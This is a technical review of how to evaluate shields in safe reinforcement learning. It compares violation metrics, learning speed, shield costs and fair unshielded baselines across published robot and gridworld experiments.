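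| | Hasty robot | Slow robot |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000 | 200 |
| Crashes | 500 | 160 |
| Crashes per episode | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Crashes per 1,000 steps | 5 | 1.6 |
| Crashes per delivery | 1 | 4 |

The hasty robot crashes less per episode and per delivery, but the slow robot crashes less per step. Even the total number of crashes depends on whether training length is set in steps or episodes. If both robots trained for 200 episodes instead of 100,000 steps, the hasty robot would crash 100 times and the slow one 160 times.

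The number of violations should be divided by whatever quantity the application holds fixed. A company with a fixed number of parcels to deliver should care about crashes per delivery. For a patrol robot that must operate eight hours a day, crashes per step are more relevant, provided that each step represents the same amount of time for both agents.

Counting violations per episode can also hide progress. In the pendulum task of Hamilton and colleagues, a violation ends the episode. Suppose an unshielded agent fails after 20 steps early in training and after 190 steps later. It still has one violation per episode, but its violations per step have fallen by almost 90%.

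### When episodes end early

The average cost per episode equals the cost rate multiplied by the average episode length. Ray and colleagues use this relationship to check whether a training run met its limit on average. An agent can therefore also meet the limit by ending its episodes sooner. With a cost rate of 0.1, an agent has an average cost of 100 if its episodes last 1,000 steps, but only 20 if it falls over after 200. The shorter episodes meet a limit of 25, although the agent is no safer per step.

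Eckel and colleagues found this effect with Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to run without exceeding a speed limit and whose episode ends if it falls. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, another constrained agent, but its episodes were much shorter and its longest violations took up a larger share of each one (an EMCC of 0.85, against 0.76 for SAC-LB). In the last third, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower EMCC, at 0.24 against 0.90. Its cost rate over the whole of training was also much lower (0.17 against 0.73).

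Dividing violations by episode length also distorts the comparison, because a robot that speeds for 17 steps and falls on the 20th scores 0.85, the same as one that speeds for 850 steps out of 1,000.

Some algorithms end an episode when its cost gets too high. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, included versions of PPO and TRPO that do this. They note that the stopping rule is why some of these agents have a reported cost of exactly 25.00, which is also the limit.

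If every episode ends when its cost reaches 25, an average cost of 25.00 means that practically every episode reached the maximum. Without that rule, the same average would normally suggest an agent that keeps its cost almost exactly at the allowed limit. For example, an agent that is unsafe on a quarter of its steps reaches a cost of 25 after about 100 steps, and the episode ends. The same behaviour over 1,000 steps would have produced a cost of 250.

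The lower cost that results from ending an episode at the limit is genuine if the real system would also shut down at that point, but it is not comparable with the cost of an agent whose episodes continue. Researchers can test both agents under the same stopping rule and also report episode lengths and cost rates. If the task still makes sense after the limit, they can also let the simulation continue and record the further cost.

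### Why an intervention is not a violation

When a shield blocks a proposed action because its estimated risk is too high, nothing unsafe has happened. Not every intervention prevents an accident, either. On the grid with the pit, moving right from A2 carries a 9% risk of a later fall, so a shield that blocks this move 100 times prevents about nine falls. The other 91 moves would have been harmless if the robot had acted cautiously afterwards.

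Counting a shield's interventions can rank agents in the opposite order from counting safety violations. In the drone results of Heck and colleagues, the additive shield with a threshold of 5% blocked 79% of the greedy agent's choices and only 16% of the random agent's, but the greedy agent was the safer of the two under the shield.

Interventions show how much an agent depends on its shield. If they become rarer during training while the shield stays the same, the agent is probably learning to avoid the actions that the shield blocks, or the states where it blocks them. If they remain frequent, the agent may have learned to rely on the corrections, or the shield may be too cautious, and the count alone cannot show which. Counts are also hard to compare between different shields, because a slight change to a steering command and an emergency stop both count as one intervention.

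A pre-shield blocks actions before the agent chooses, so there may be no violations to count. Researchers can record how often the shield blocks at least one action, but the agent might not have chosen it anyway. If the policy gives a probability for every action before the shield blocks any, the total probability of the blocked actions is a better guide to what the agent would have done.

### Checking the state independently

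A shielded agent's violation count can be zero simply because of how the researchers define a violation. If a violation means carrying out an action that the shield would block, a working post-shield guarantees a count of zero, even if its model of the task is wrong. For example, when the robot on the grid slides three times as often as the shield's model assumes, it falls into the pit in 9% of episodes even though it never carries out a blocked action.

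Violations should be counted by code that checks the actual state of the task without using the shield's model or its decisions. On the grid, this means counting how often the robot is in the pit. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in their 2022 comparison by scoring every method with the task's own cost signal. One of those methods, Safety Layer, chooses actions that its linear model predicts to be safe, but the cost signal recorded violations on 12.7% of the trained agent's steps in the running task and 18.8% in a task where a quadrotor follows a path. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in the linear model and to a correction that looks only one step ahead.

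An independent check needs a definition of "unsafe" that comes from the task and applies equally to both agents. In the docking task, for example, the check should record crashes as well as speeding, because a spacecraft can crash without breaking the shield's speed limit.

The check should also run often enough to catch brief violations. CRAX's ant chooses an action every 0.05 seconds, and at 2.62 metres per second it travels 13 centimetres in that time. Checking only when the ant chooses an action could miss a brief contact between actions. If the simulator calculates motion in smaller steps, the check can run at each one.

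Recording the shield's decisions alongside the independent check makes failures easier to diagnose:

| Shield's decision | No violation follows | A violation follows |
|---|---|---|
| Allows the action | Normal operation | The model was wrong, or the agent took a permitted risk and was unlucky |
| Changes the action | The change may have prevented an accident, or may have been unnecessary | The replacement failed, or no safe action was left |

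In a simulator, researchers can investigate the unclear cases by saving the state at each intervention, running a copy in which the agent's original action goes ahead, and measuring how often a violation follows. The result depends on how the agent acts afterwards, so the copy should use the same policy as the original run. If the independent check counts no violations in the original run, that is a real finding about the agent and its shield, but how low a violation rate it supports depends on the number of episodes tested.

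## Do shielded agents learn faster?

Shielded agents often learn faster on tasks where rewards are rare and mistakes end the episode early. They can learn more slowly when the shield blocks the quickest route or keeps the agent away from useful experience. The comparison also depends on how researchers measure learning speed and whether they count the data and computing time the shield uses.

### Measures of learning speed

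Researchers usually pause training at regular intervals, test the agent and plot its average return. Let $\hat R(t)$ be the return in a test after $t$ steps of training, and let training last $T$ steps. There are several ways to reduce this curve to a single number:

- *Steps to a target return* is the number of training steps before the agent reaches a chosen return and stays there.
- *Area under the reward curve*, divided by $T$, is the average return over training, $\frac1T\int_0^T\hat R(t)\,dt$. Tomilin and colleagues report a measure of this kind, called reward efficiency, for CRAX.
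- *Steps to a safe, stable point* is the number of steps before the agent keeps its return above the target and its cost within the limit.
- *Goals reached safely* is the number of episodes in which the agent reached its goal and also met the safety requirement.

These measures can rank agents differently. Suppose Agent A's return rises steadily from 0 to 80 over the first 200,000 steps and then stays there. Agent B's return rises steadily from 0 to 100 over the first 600,000 steps and then stays there. Agent A exceeds the cost limit until step 700,000, and Agent B until step 300,000.

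| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to a return of 75 | 187,500 | 450,000 |
| Steps to a return of 90 | Never | 540,000 |
| Average return over 1 million steps | 72 | 70 |
| Average return over 2 million steps | 76 | 85 |
| Steps to a return of 75 within the cost limit | 700,000 | 450,000 |

Which agent looks faster depends on the target and the length of training. The order changes again in the last row because Agent A learns the task long before it learns the constraint. A shielded agent with a correct model meets its safety requirement from the start, so this measure includes only the time it takes to learn the task. For an unshielded agent, it also includes the time needed to learn what is dangerous. This comparison is reasonable if nobody would use an agent that breaks the limit.

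*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) proposes two measures based on safely reached goals, the Safe Goal Count and the Average Safe Goal Rate. Each is meant to give researchers a single number so that they don't have to weigh reward against cost. The test task is a maze in which each step on a marked tile costs 1 and the agent has a budget of 5. In such a task, an agent gets no credit for rushing across the marked tiles or for staying safe by standing still. But these measures need a task with a clear goal, and they treat an agent one unit over budget the same as one a hundred over.

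The learning curve can also mislead. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) plots the return of the best policy found so far. This curve can never fall, so it doesn't show whether an agent forgets a task after learning it.

### Episodes, steps and seconds

A shield that prevents crashes makes episodes longer, so shielded agents often appear to learn faster when performance is plotted against episodes but slower when it is plotted against steps.

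| | Unshielded | Shielded |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to reach the target return | 1,000 | 400 |
| Average episode length | 15 steps | 50 steps |
| Steps to reach the target return | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Computing time per step | 2 ms | 10 ms |
| Computing time to reach the target return | 30 s | 200 s |

The shielded agent needs less than half as many episodes, but a third more steps and almost seven times as much computing time.

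A shield can make episodes much longer in real benchmarks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields on six small grid tasks in which the agent has only limited or noisy information about its surroundings. In a maze of traps called Obstacle, an agent that acts at random crashes after about 12 steps. With a shield it cannot crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. At those lengths, the 5,000 episodes used to train one of the paper's algorithms would take about 60,000 steps without a shield and 235,000 with one. A comparison at equal episodes would therefore give the shielded agent almost four times as much experience. However, Carr and colleagues also trained agents for a fixed 100,000 steps and found that the shield still helped, so longer episodes cannot fully explain its benefit.

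Waga and colleagues plotted the same training runs in several ways. Their shielded agent usually learned about as fast as the unshielded agent when measured by episodes, and faster on two of seven tasks. It was slower on two other tasks when measured by steps, probably because its episodes were longer. It was usually much slower when measured by computing time. But the shielded agent's return rose faster on all seven tasks when plotted against the number of unsafe episodes so far.

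The right axis for a learning curve depends on what is scarce. Steps matter most for a robot that learns in real time, and episodes matter if a person has to carry the robot back to the start after each one. For an agent that learns in a simulator, computing time may be the only constraint. If each accident destroys equipment, the number of unsafe episodes is the most useful axis.

### Why a shield can speed up learning

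An agent usually begins by acting more or less at random. If one of its four actions is fatal at every step, it has about a 6% chance (0.75^10) of surviving ten steps, so it will rarely reach a reward that takes ten steps to reach. A shield that blocks the fatal action lets the agent survive all ten steps every time and leaves it with three actions to try instead of four.

In the experiments of Carr and colleagues, unshielded agents committed a violation in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes. These tasks give most of their reward at the end, so an agent that crashes early learns little about how to succeed. In the Avoid task, where an agent loses 1,000 points if a patrolling robot catches it, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner. It scored about −100, while the best possible score was 991.

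A shield can also keep the agent out of dead ends. Carr and colleagues describe a choice between three regions. In region A, the agent is safe but can never reach the goal. In region B, it always reaches the goal eventually. In region C, it may reach the goal quickly but has a small chance of disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters region B only a third of the time, and it may mistakenly favor region C for a long while after some quick successes there. Their shield leaves only region B open, because it requires the agent to avoid disaster and keep the goal within reach.

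A shield that only prevented disaster would also leave region A open. Part of the faster learning may therefore come from information in the shield about the task rather than about danger. When a study reports that a shield speeds up learning, it helps to check whether the shield's safety requirement refers to the goal.

Another possible explanation is that the shield gives the agent more information. Carr and colleagues tested this on Obstacle by giving an unshielded agent a list of the actions the shield would allow and a list of the states it might be in. A shielded agent that received only the ordinary observations still did much better. The unshielded agent had to learn what the list of allowed actions meant and could ignore it, whereas the shield enforced it from the first step.

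The benefit shrinks when the task is easy to learn or the shield rarely has to intervene. When Carr and colleagues let the agents see everything, the unshielded agent quickly learned the best policy on all six tasks. On Evade, where the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it, the shield made little difference. It blocked few actions, and an unshielded agent could take many of those without usually being caught. Rewards also remained rare, as an agent acting at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one.

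### Why a shield can slow learning down

A shield can force an agent onto a longer route. On the grid with the pit, the long route takes 6.6 moves on average and the short one takes 4.2, so in 1,000 moves a shielded robot completes about 150 episodes and an unshielded one about 240. If episodes are limited to five moves, the shielded robot can never reach the goal, because the long route takes six even without slides. An unshielded robot on the short route would reach the goal in about 80% of these episodes and fall into the pit in nearly 10%.

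Carr and colleagues found the same effect on a task called Refuel, in which a rover has to cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. It can recharge at certain stations, but its movements are uncertain. Just before the rover might drift too far from a station, the shield makes it turn back and recharge, so it may need several attempts to reach the goal. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never reached it. The unshielded rover broke the safety requirement by taking the risk of running out of energy, but it reached the goal in under 13 steps in many episodes and earned a higher return.

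The unshielded rover's advantage faded as Carr and colleagues allowed longer episodes, because the shielded rover had more chances for its movements to turn out well. A seemingly minor setting like the time limit can therefore decide this comparison. Researchers should check that at least one policy can reach the goal within the time limit without breaking the shield's rules. If none can, the experiment measures the conflict between the time limit and the shield rather than how fast the agent learns.

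A shield also narrows the agent's experience, so if it blocks safe actions, the agent may never discover a better policy. Waga and colleagues suspect that this happened on two tasks where their shield lowered the final return. The tasks were a five-by-five grid shared with another robot and a simulated pavement where a robot has to stay off the road. Their shield generalises from past accidents, and they think it blocked some useful actions that merely resembled dangerous ones.

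### What the shield uses up

A learning curve that starts at the first training step leaves out the work of building the shield. Someone may have to write a model or collect data for one, and software then has to compute the shield. The shield may also add computing time to every training step.

The calculation can be quick. Carr and colleagues reported times ranging from 2 seconds for a task with 37 states to 167 seconds for one with 5,976. Their models also need less detail than those used for a probabilistic shield, because they include which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is. Human effort is harder to measure, but researchers could report how many hours they spent on the model and whether they adjusted it after seeing the results.

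The data used to build a shield should count as experience. Suppose a team collects 40,000 steps of data to build a shield, and the shielded agent then reaches the target return after 30,000 steps of training, while an unshielded agent takes 60,000. The shielded agent looks twice as fast on the learning curve, but it has used 70,000 steps in total. If the team reuses the shield for a second task with the same dangers and training times, the totals for both tasks are 100,000 steps with the shield and 120,000 without. A fair report would list the steps used to build the shield separately, so that readers can divide them among the tasks they expect to train.

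The time a shield adds to each step can outweigh its other effects on learning speed. On a driving task in the experiments of Waga and colleagues, 200,000 training steps took 866 seconds without a shield and 10,087 seconds with one, or about 46 milliseconds more per step. In the same time, the unshielded agent could have trained for almost twelve times as many steps, although it would have crashed many more times. On a racing task with a slower simulator, the shield added about 24 milliseconds per step, but training took only 1.6 times as long.

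### Shields that learn from accidents

Some shields start with no model of the task and build one while the agent trains. The shield of Waga and colleagues works as follows:

1. It records each episode as a sequence of actions and observations, and stores all the sequences in a tree.
2. It merges points in the tree that seem to have the same future. To merge two points, it requires a shared sequence of later events of at least a certain length, so that it doesn't generalise from too little evidence.
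3. It treats the merged tree as a model and blocks every action that could lead to a violation according to that model.
4. It allows any action that the agent hasn't tried yet, and updates the model as new episodes come in.

Merging lets the shield block some dangerous actions before the agent has tried them. But the agent must still have some accidents, because the shield starts with no information. Waga and colleagues compared the shielded agent with a plain agent on seven tasks, with 30 runs of each. Each cell gives the plain agent's result, then the shielded agent's.

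| Task | Unsafe training episodes | Return of best policy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaterTank | 1,884 / 177 | 918.9 / 921.8 | 1,860 / 6,081 |
| GridWorld | 6,996 / 5,623 | 0.37 / 0.07 | 177 / 4,549 |
| CliffWalk | 1,493 / 478 | −69.1 / −65.9 | 355 / 839 |
| Taxi | 8,723 / 38 | −147.6 / −92.9 | 336 / 612 |
| SelfDrivingCar | 6,403 / 5,662 | 28.8 / 29.8 | 866 / 10,087 |
| SideWalk | 374 / 273 | 0.93 / 0.67 | 763 / 6,396 |
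| CarRacing | 180 / 42 | 375.5 / 622.1 | 7,650 / 12,532 |

The shield cut unsafe episodes by 91% on WaterTank and by more than 99% on Taxi, but by only 12% on SelfDrivingCar. One possible reason is that the shield receives the car's position only as a square 60 pixels wide, and its heading as one of eight directions. The car moves 30 pixels per step, so a safe turn and a crash may begin from the same square and heading. On SideWalk, the number of unsafe episodes varied so much between runs that the average reduction of 100 could easily be due to chance.

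Generalising from accidents seems to be important. Waga and colleagues also tested safe padding, an existing method that learns a model without merging similar situations. It had 1,892 unsafe episodes on WaterTank, no better than the plain agent. It reduced unsafe episodes on Taxi to 2,057, but the shield that merges similar situations had only 38.

Waga and colleagues assume that a task has no hidden randomness and modified their benchmarks to match. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. Its method merges two points in the tree if a statistical test finds no difference between their futures, and it estimates the probability of each outcome from how often it occurred. It uses the resulting model to calculate the risk of each action over a fixed number of future steps. The first shield allows every action, and the method builds a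 new one after each batch of episodes. Tappler and colleagues tested the method on slippery gridworlds and report that the shields prevented many violations as the learned models improved.

### Shields that wait for enough data

A more cautious shield treats anything it hasn't measured as dangerous. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that samples every action in every state many times before training. For each probability, it calculates an interval that should contain the true value, rather than a single estimate, and then builds a shield for the worst probabilities within those intervals.

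The grid with the pit shows how the amount of data affects such a shield. Suppose the robot tries each move 10, 100 or 1,000 times and slides in exactly a tenth of the trials. The table uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also uses.

| Trials of each move | Slides | 95% interval for sliding | Worst-case risk of moving right from A3 |
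|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 44.5% | 19.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.2% to 12.0% | 1.3% |

The true risk is 0.9%. With a threshold of 5%, the shield would close both routes after 10 trials, and the robot could never leave column A. After 100 trials it would open the long route. The actual method makes each interval wider than in this example, so that all of them hold at once with 95% confidence, and it limits the risk over a whole episode.

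A shield that uses single estimates could make the opposite mistake. There is a 35% chance that ten attempts to move right from B2 would include no slides. The shield would then calculate a risk of zero for the short route and let the agent take it.

The experiments followed this pattern on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. With few samples, the robust shields kept the agent well within its safety requirement but lowered its return. On a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more samples, the return approached that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Shields based on single estimates often gave a high return but frequently missed the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. Each result averages only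 three runs, with 15 test episodes to measure safety, which is too few to confirm very low violation rates.

These samples came from a simulator. Collecting them on a real system could defeat the purpose of the shield. The grid has 28 combinations of tile and move, so trying each one 100 times would take 2,800 moves. About 220 of those would end in the pit, because the robot has to try moving into it as well as past it. On a physical robot, those falls would all count toward the shielded agent's total.

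Data alone also cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, however often the robot tries a move. The method therefore needs prior knowledge, either a list of the possible outcomes or the lowest probability that any possible outcome can have.

### Shields that learn how a machine moves

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) combines a learned model with a backup controller for continuous systems. The learned model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value with a margin of error, which is smaller where the model has more data. Much like the ready-made pendulum shield, this shield checks each action by predicting what would happen if the backup controller took over afterwards, but it uses the learned model to make the predictions. The predictions, including their margins of error, must stay within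 the permitted range and end in a region where the backup controller is known to be safe.

The model improves as the agent gathers experience, so some violations occurred early in training. By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test on all ten tasks. On cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it reached the best possible return more than ten times faster than the constrained agents CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

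That speed is weak evidence for shielding, however, because the shielded agent also practises inside the learned model and so needs far fewer steps in the task itself. The two constrained agents had no such model. Measuring the shield's contribution would require an unshielded agent that practises in the same model.

The shield also lowered reward on a second version of cartpole, in which the cart has to move at a set speed. The shielded agent had an average return of 31, compared with 152 for CPO and 171 for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO was safe in 98% of tests and PPO-Lagrangian in 81%.

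The method requires the designer to supply the backup controller and its safe region. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, Goodall derived the controller from the simulator's own equations of motion. The shield then intervened at every step, so the backup controller made every decision. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and earned exactly the 1,000 points available for doing so, but this score doesn't measure what the agent learned.

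Checking an action can take a long time. On cartpole, with 1,000 data points in the model, Goodall measured 0.75 seconds for a check that looks 5 steps ahead and 6.5 seconds for one that looks 100 steps ahead. An alternative that simulates 5,000 random futures took 6.9 seconds for 5 steps and 116 seconds for 100. Even the fastest check would be too slow for a robot that has to act several times a second.

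### When the model is wrong

Some errors in a shield's model only make the shield more cautious, as in MiniGridSafe's patrol task. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield that only has to avoid unsafe states remains valid if its model includes outcomes that never happen. If the model leaves out an outcome that does happen, the guarantee fails. A shield that also has to keep the goal within reach needs the exact list of possible outcomes, since it might otherwise rely on a path to the goal that doesn't exist.

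For a probabilistic shield, small errors can add up. Let $\eta$ be the largest error in the probability that one action leads to any given set of next states. Over $T$ steps, the true probability of a violation under a fixed policy can differ from the model's by at most

$$|P_{\text{true}}-P_{\text{model}}|\le T\eta .$$

With an error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the true risk could be as high as 11% when the predicted risk is 1%. This is a worst case, and the difference is often much smaller because most errors don't occur next to a danger.

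Researchers can test the effect of model errors by changing the task and leaving the shield as it is. On the grid, the shield predicts falls in 1% of episodes on the long route. The actual figure is 4% if the chance of sliding is 20% instead of 10%, and it exceeds 5% once that chance passes about 22%. Plotting violations against the size of the error is more informative than a single test with a perfect model. Researchers can run the same test for other errors, such as a delayed control signal or an obstacle missing from the model.

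Researchers can also compare the shield's predictions with what happens. For example, they could collect states where the predicted risk is about 2%, run many episodes from each, and count the violations. The agent has to follow the safest policy in these episodes, because the predicted risk is calculated for that policy. Researchers should also record every outcome to which the model assigns zero probability. Even one such outcome proves that the model is incomplete, and it may occur long before an accident.

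Goodall tested the Gaussian-process shield's assumption that predicted states follow a bell-shaped distribution. The states mostly passed the statistical tests on cartpole, but on the tasks with obstacles they failed at more than half of the prediction steps, including every step from the twelfth to the twentieth. Goodall considers the assumption broadly valid, and with 5,000 samples such tests can detect departures too small to matter. The shielded agent was also safe in the final evaluation on these tasks. But the safety guarantee depends on the unlikely outcomes, so a more direct test would be to count how often the actual state falls outside the region that the shield predicted.

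## Which unshielded agent is a fair opponent?

Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate studies of safe reinforcement learning using the studies' original source code, and found inconsistencies that made the task easier for the safe agents. When they corrected these, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. In their introduction, they describe three inconsistencies to look for, any one of which can be enough to skew a comparison. They don't name the studies there or say how many there were, so readers can't use the finding to dismiss any particular result.

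### Three ways to handicap the unshielded agent

The first inconsistency is that some studies changed the starting states only for the shielded agent, so the unshielded agent had to learn the task from a wider range of situations. In the pendulum task, for example, episodes start at up to 0.8 radians from vertical, and a tilt of more than 1 radian is a violation. If the shielded agent always started within 0.1 radians of vertical, only the unshielded agent would have to learn to recover from starting tilts close to that limit.

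Restricting the starting states can be reasonable, because a shield's guarantee usually holds only if the agent starts in the safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) states this as an assumption of its theory. If the starting states are restricted, both agents should start from the restricted set.

The second inconsistency is making the unshielded agent learn to recover from accidents that should have ended the episode. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish breaking a speed limit, after which a vehicle can slow down and carry on, from crashing, after which it can't continue. A simple simulator may let a crashed vehicle keep driving. The unshielded agent then has to learn what to do after a crash as well as the original task, while the shielded agent never faces this problem. If an unshielded pendulum falls after 20 steps of a 200-step episode and the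 simulation continues, up to 90% of the agent's experience in that episode is of a fallen pendulum.

The third inconsistency is tuning the safe method's settings, such as its learning rate, while leaving the ordinary method at its defaults. Carr and colleagues avoided this by using the same settings with and without a shield, mostly the defaults from a software library. They also tried other learning rates and network sizes on two tasks. Identical settings can still favour one agent, since a shield changes the experience the agent learns from. Giving each method the same number of tuning trials would be fairer.

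The task itself can also be tuned to one algorithm. The rewards in the spacecraft docking task were chosen with the learning algorithm PPO in mind, which Hamilton and colleagues say helps explain why another algorithm, SAC, struggled there. A shielded PPO agent would have an advantage over an unshielded SAC agent on this task even if the shield did nothing.

### What each opponent tests

Even with the same starting states, stopping rule and tuning effort, the result depends on which unshielded agent the shielded agent is compared with. The table adds an *informed agent*, which receives the shield's knowledge as part of its observation but can still choose any action.

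| Opponent | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | The combined effect of everything the shield brings |
| Penalised agent | Whether the shield does better than safety information in the reward |
| Constrained agent | Whether the shield does better than another method designed for safety |
| Informed agent | The effect of enforcing the knowledge rather than just supplying it |

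Pranger and Könighofer's experiments on their lava task come closest to the first row. They trained shielded PPO agents with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and one agent without a shield. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept touching lava throughout. The experiment shows that the complete shielded setup works, including the shield's perfect model. The unshielded agent did lose a point for touching lava, so it was mildly penalised.

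Information about risk may not be enough to make an agent safer. If the plain agent on the grid with the pit were given the risk of every move, it would still take the short route after perfect training, because that route has the higher expected return. Its training would also have to discourage risk, for example through a penalty or a cost limit.

A penalty can use the same information as the shield. Suppose the robot loses points whenever it moves right from A2, the move that the shield would block. On the short route it makes this move 1.11 times per episode on average, so a penalty of about 1.3 points is enough to make the long route better, whereas a penalty for falling has to be about 16 points. The robot also receives the penalty for the move every time it tries it, whether or not it falls. If a shielded agent beats an agent penalised only for falling, part of its advantage may therefore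 come from better information.

### Shields and state estimators

Carr and colleagues tested how much enforcement helps on their six tasks with limited information. They trained agents with a *state estimator*, with a shield, with both, and with neither, building both aids from the same model. The state estimator lists every state the agent might be in, given what it has seen and done so far, and adds this list to the agent's observation. The shield uses the same list to determine which actions to block.

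A state estimator can make a task much easier. Suppose an agent sees an orange or blue signal at the start and has to choose the matching action at the end. Without an estimator, the agent must learn to remember the colour, which an estimator would already record in its list of possible states.

In the experiments, the estimator sped up learning, but the shield helped more. The two also worked well together. In Obstacle, a maze of traps, a shielded agent without the estimator took about 2,000 episodes to learn how its observations related to its position and to the value of each action, while one with the estimator learned this quickly.

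Averaged over the six tasks, unshielded agents still had 1,023 violations in 5,000 episodes after training, and shielded agents had none.

One episode in Obstacle shows why the estimator wasn't enough. The agent might have been in either of two columns. Moving south was good from one column but could lead to a trap from the other. The agent valued moving south at 784 points, more than any other move, so it went south twice and hit a trap, losing 1,000 points. When the list contained only positions in the more dangerous column, the agent valued the same move at −456. It had learned about the danger but judged the risk worth taking when it was unsure of its position. A shield would have blocked the move because it was unsafe from at least one possible position.

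The unshielded agent that also saw the shield's list of allowed actions was tested only on Obstacle, and it might have used the list better with a different network or more training.

Carr and colleagues also tried helping the unshielded agent with a more informative reward, such as one based on its distance from the goal. Agents learned faster at first, but some finished with worse results, and the new reward seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. The shielded agent had the higher return with either reward.

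### Head-to-head tests with constrained agents

In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) gave a constrained opponent extra training. Their shield works with Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its task and practises inside that model. Before each action, the shield uses the learned model to simulate several possible futures and replaces the action if too many contain a violation. They call this *latent shielding* because the model uses a compressed, or latent, description of the task.

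The shielded agent's opponents are an unshielded Dreamer and CPO, a constrained agent that has no model. In one task, the agent collects targets on a grid while avoiding red tiles. In the other, a car has to stop near the edge of a cliff, and its controls sometimes stick. CPO trained for twice as long as the others on the grid and five times as long on the cliff. Each table cell lists the reward, violations per test episode, and total violations in training, in that order.

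| Task | Shielded Dreamer | Unshielded Dreamer | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 15,067 / 0.30 / 1,262 | 13,148 / 2.25 / 2,306 | −2,925 / 13.4 / 16,455 |
| Changing grid | 8,084 / 4.50 / 14,018 | 6,825 / 33.7 / 15,309 | −1,588 / 19.6 / 18,705 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 8.57 / 0 / 58 | 10.76 / 0 / 90 | 7.56 / 3.40 / 973 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 8.10 / 0.18 / 92 | 6.63 / 0.54 / 158 | 6.44 / 0.48 / 3,126 |

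The shielded agent beat CPO on every task, but the unshielded Dreamer also earned more reward than CPO on every task, so much of the shielded agent's lead in reward seems to come from Dreamer rather than the shield. The shielded agent clearly had fewer test violations than the unshielded Dreamer on both grids. On the cliff with 10% sticking, neither agent had any test violations, and the unshielded Dreamer earned more reward on average.

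CPO was also a weak opponent on the grid. An agent that moved back and forth between two safe tiles for all 500 steps would score −500, far higher than CPO did. CPO's cost limit there was 5, and it exceeded that in testing too. Because CPO learned neither the task nor its constraint, beating it is little evidence for shielding.

The extra training also increased CPO's total violations. On the changing grid, CPO had 18,705 violations and the shielded agent had 14,018, but CPO trained for twice as long. Halving its total to adjust for this gives about 9,350, so CPO had fewer violations per step.

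A different problem arises in the experiments of Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Like the ready-made pendulum shield, their shield tests each action by simulating a backup controller. If the action fails, a planner searches for a safe alternative that also makes progress towards the goal. They compared this *planning shield* with an older one that falls back on the backup controller alone, and with three unshielded agents, over five runs. The table shows four of their 13 tasks. For unshielded agents, the second figure is violations per episode, since the shields guarantee none.

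| Task | Planning shield | Simple shield | Penalised TD3 | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle beside the route | 32.7 | 8.6 | 32.9 / 0 | 32.8 / 0 | 32.8 / 0 |
| Obstacle on the route | 20.2 | −1.8 | −1.2 / 0 | 33.0 / 0.9 | 34.1 / 6.4 |
| Two rotating walls | 12.7 | 11.5 | −3.6 / 0.3 | −6.7 / 2.1 | −3.9 / 11.8 |
| Two thick rotating walls | 13.0 | −0.9 | −4.1 / 0 | −17.4 / 2.9 | −2.8 / 6.5 |

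When the obstacle was out of the way, the unshielded agents did as well as the planning shield and had no violations at the end of training. But on all eight tasks with moving obstacles, their returns were negative. Banerjee and colleagues explain that harsh penalties taught the agents to stay away from both the obstacles and the goal.

Penalised TD3 is the closest match to the planning shield because both use the same learning algorithm. But the penalty was usually as large as the reward for reaching the goal, and a smaller one might have produced a more useful agent. TD3's episodes also continued after a violation, whereas Hamilton and colleagues would end the episode after an accident such as hitting a wall.

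The simple shield's results help show where the advantage came from. The planner made little difference with thin rotating walls, where the simple shield did nearly as well as the planning shield, but it was essential with thick walls, where the simple shield had a negative return. An unshielded agent with access to a planner would be a fairer opponent when the walls are thick.

The same kind of opponent can also perform very differently from one study to another. On a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, Banerjee and colleagues report a return of −21.3 for PPO-Lagrangian and 9.6 for CPO. Goodall used a version with added disturbances and sensor noise and reports 73.2 for PPO-Lagrangian and −30.4 for CPO, reversing their order. Both studies report a return of 81.2 for the planning shield, although Goodall removed the disturbances and noise for that shield because it needs an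 exact model. Goodall calls the comparison with constrained agents "not directly fair", since the Gaussian-process shield starts with a backup controller and a safe set.

### How long should the opponent train?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compares SAC agents with two kinds of shield against CPO and an unshielded SAC agent whose episodes end at the first violation. It trains every agent for 100,000 steps on a version of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task and 150,000 on Circle. On Goal, CPO had a much lower return than the other agents after 100,000 steps, but it caught up when it was trained until its return levelled off.

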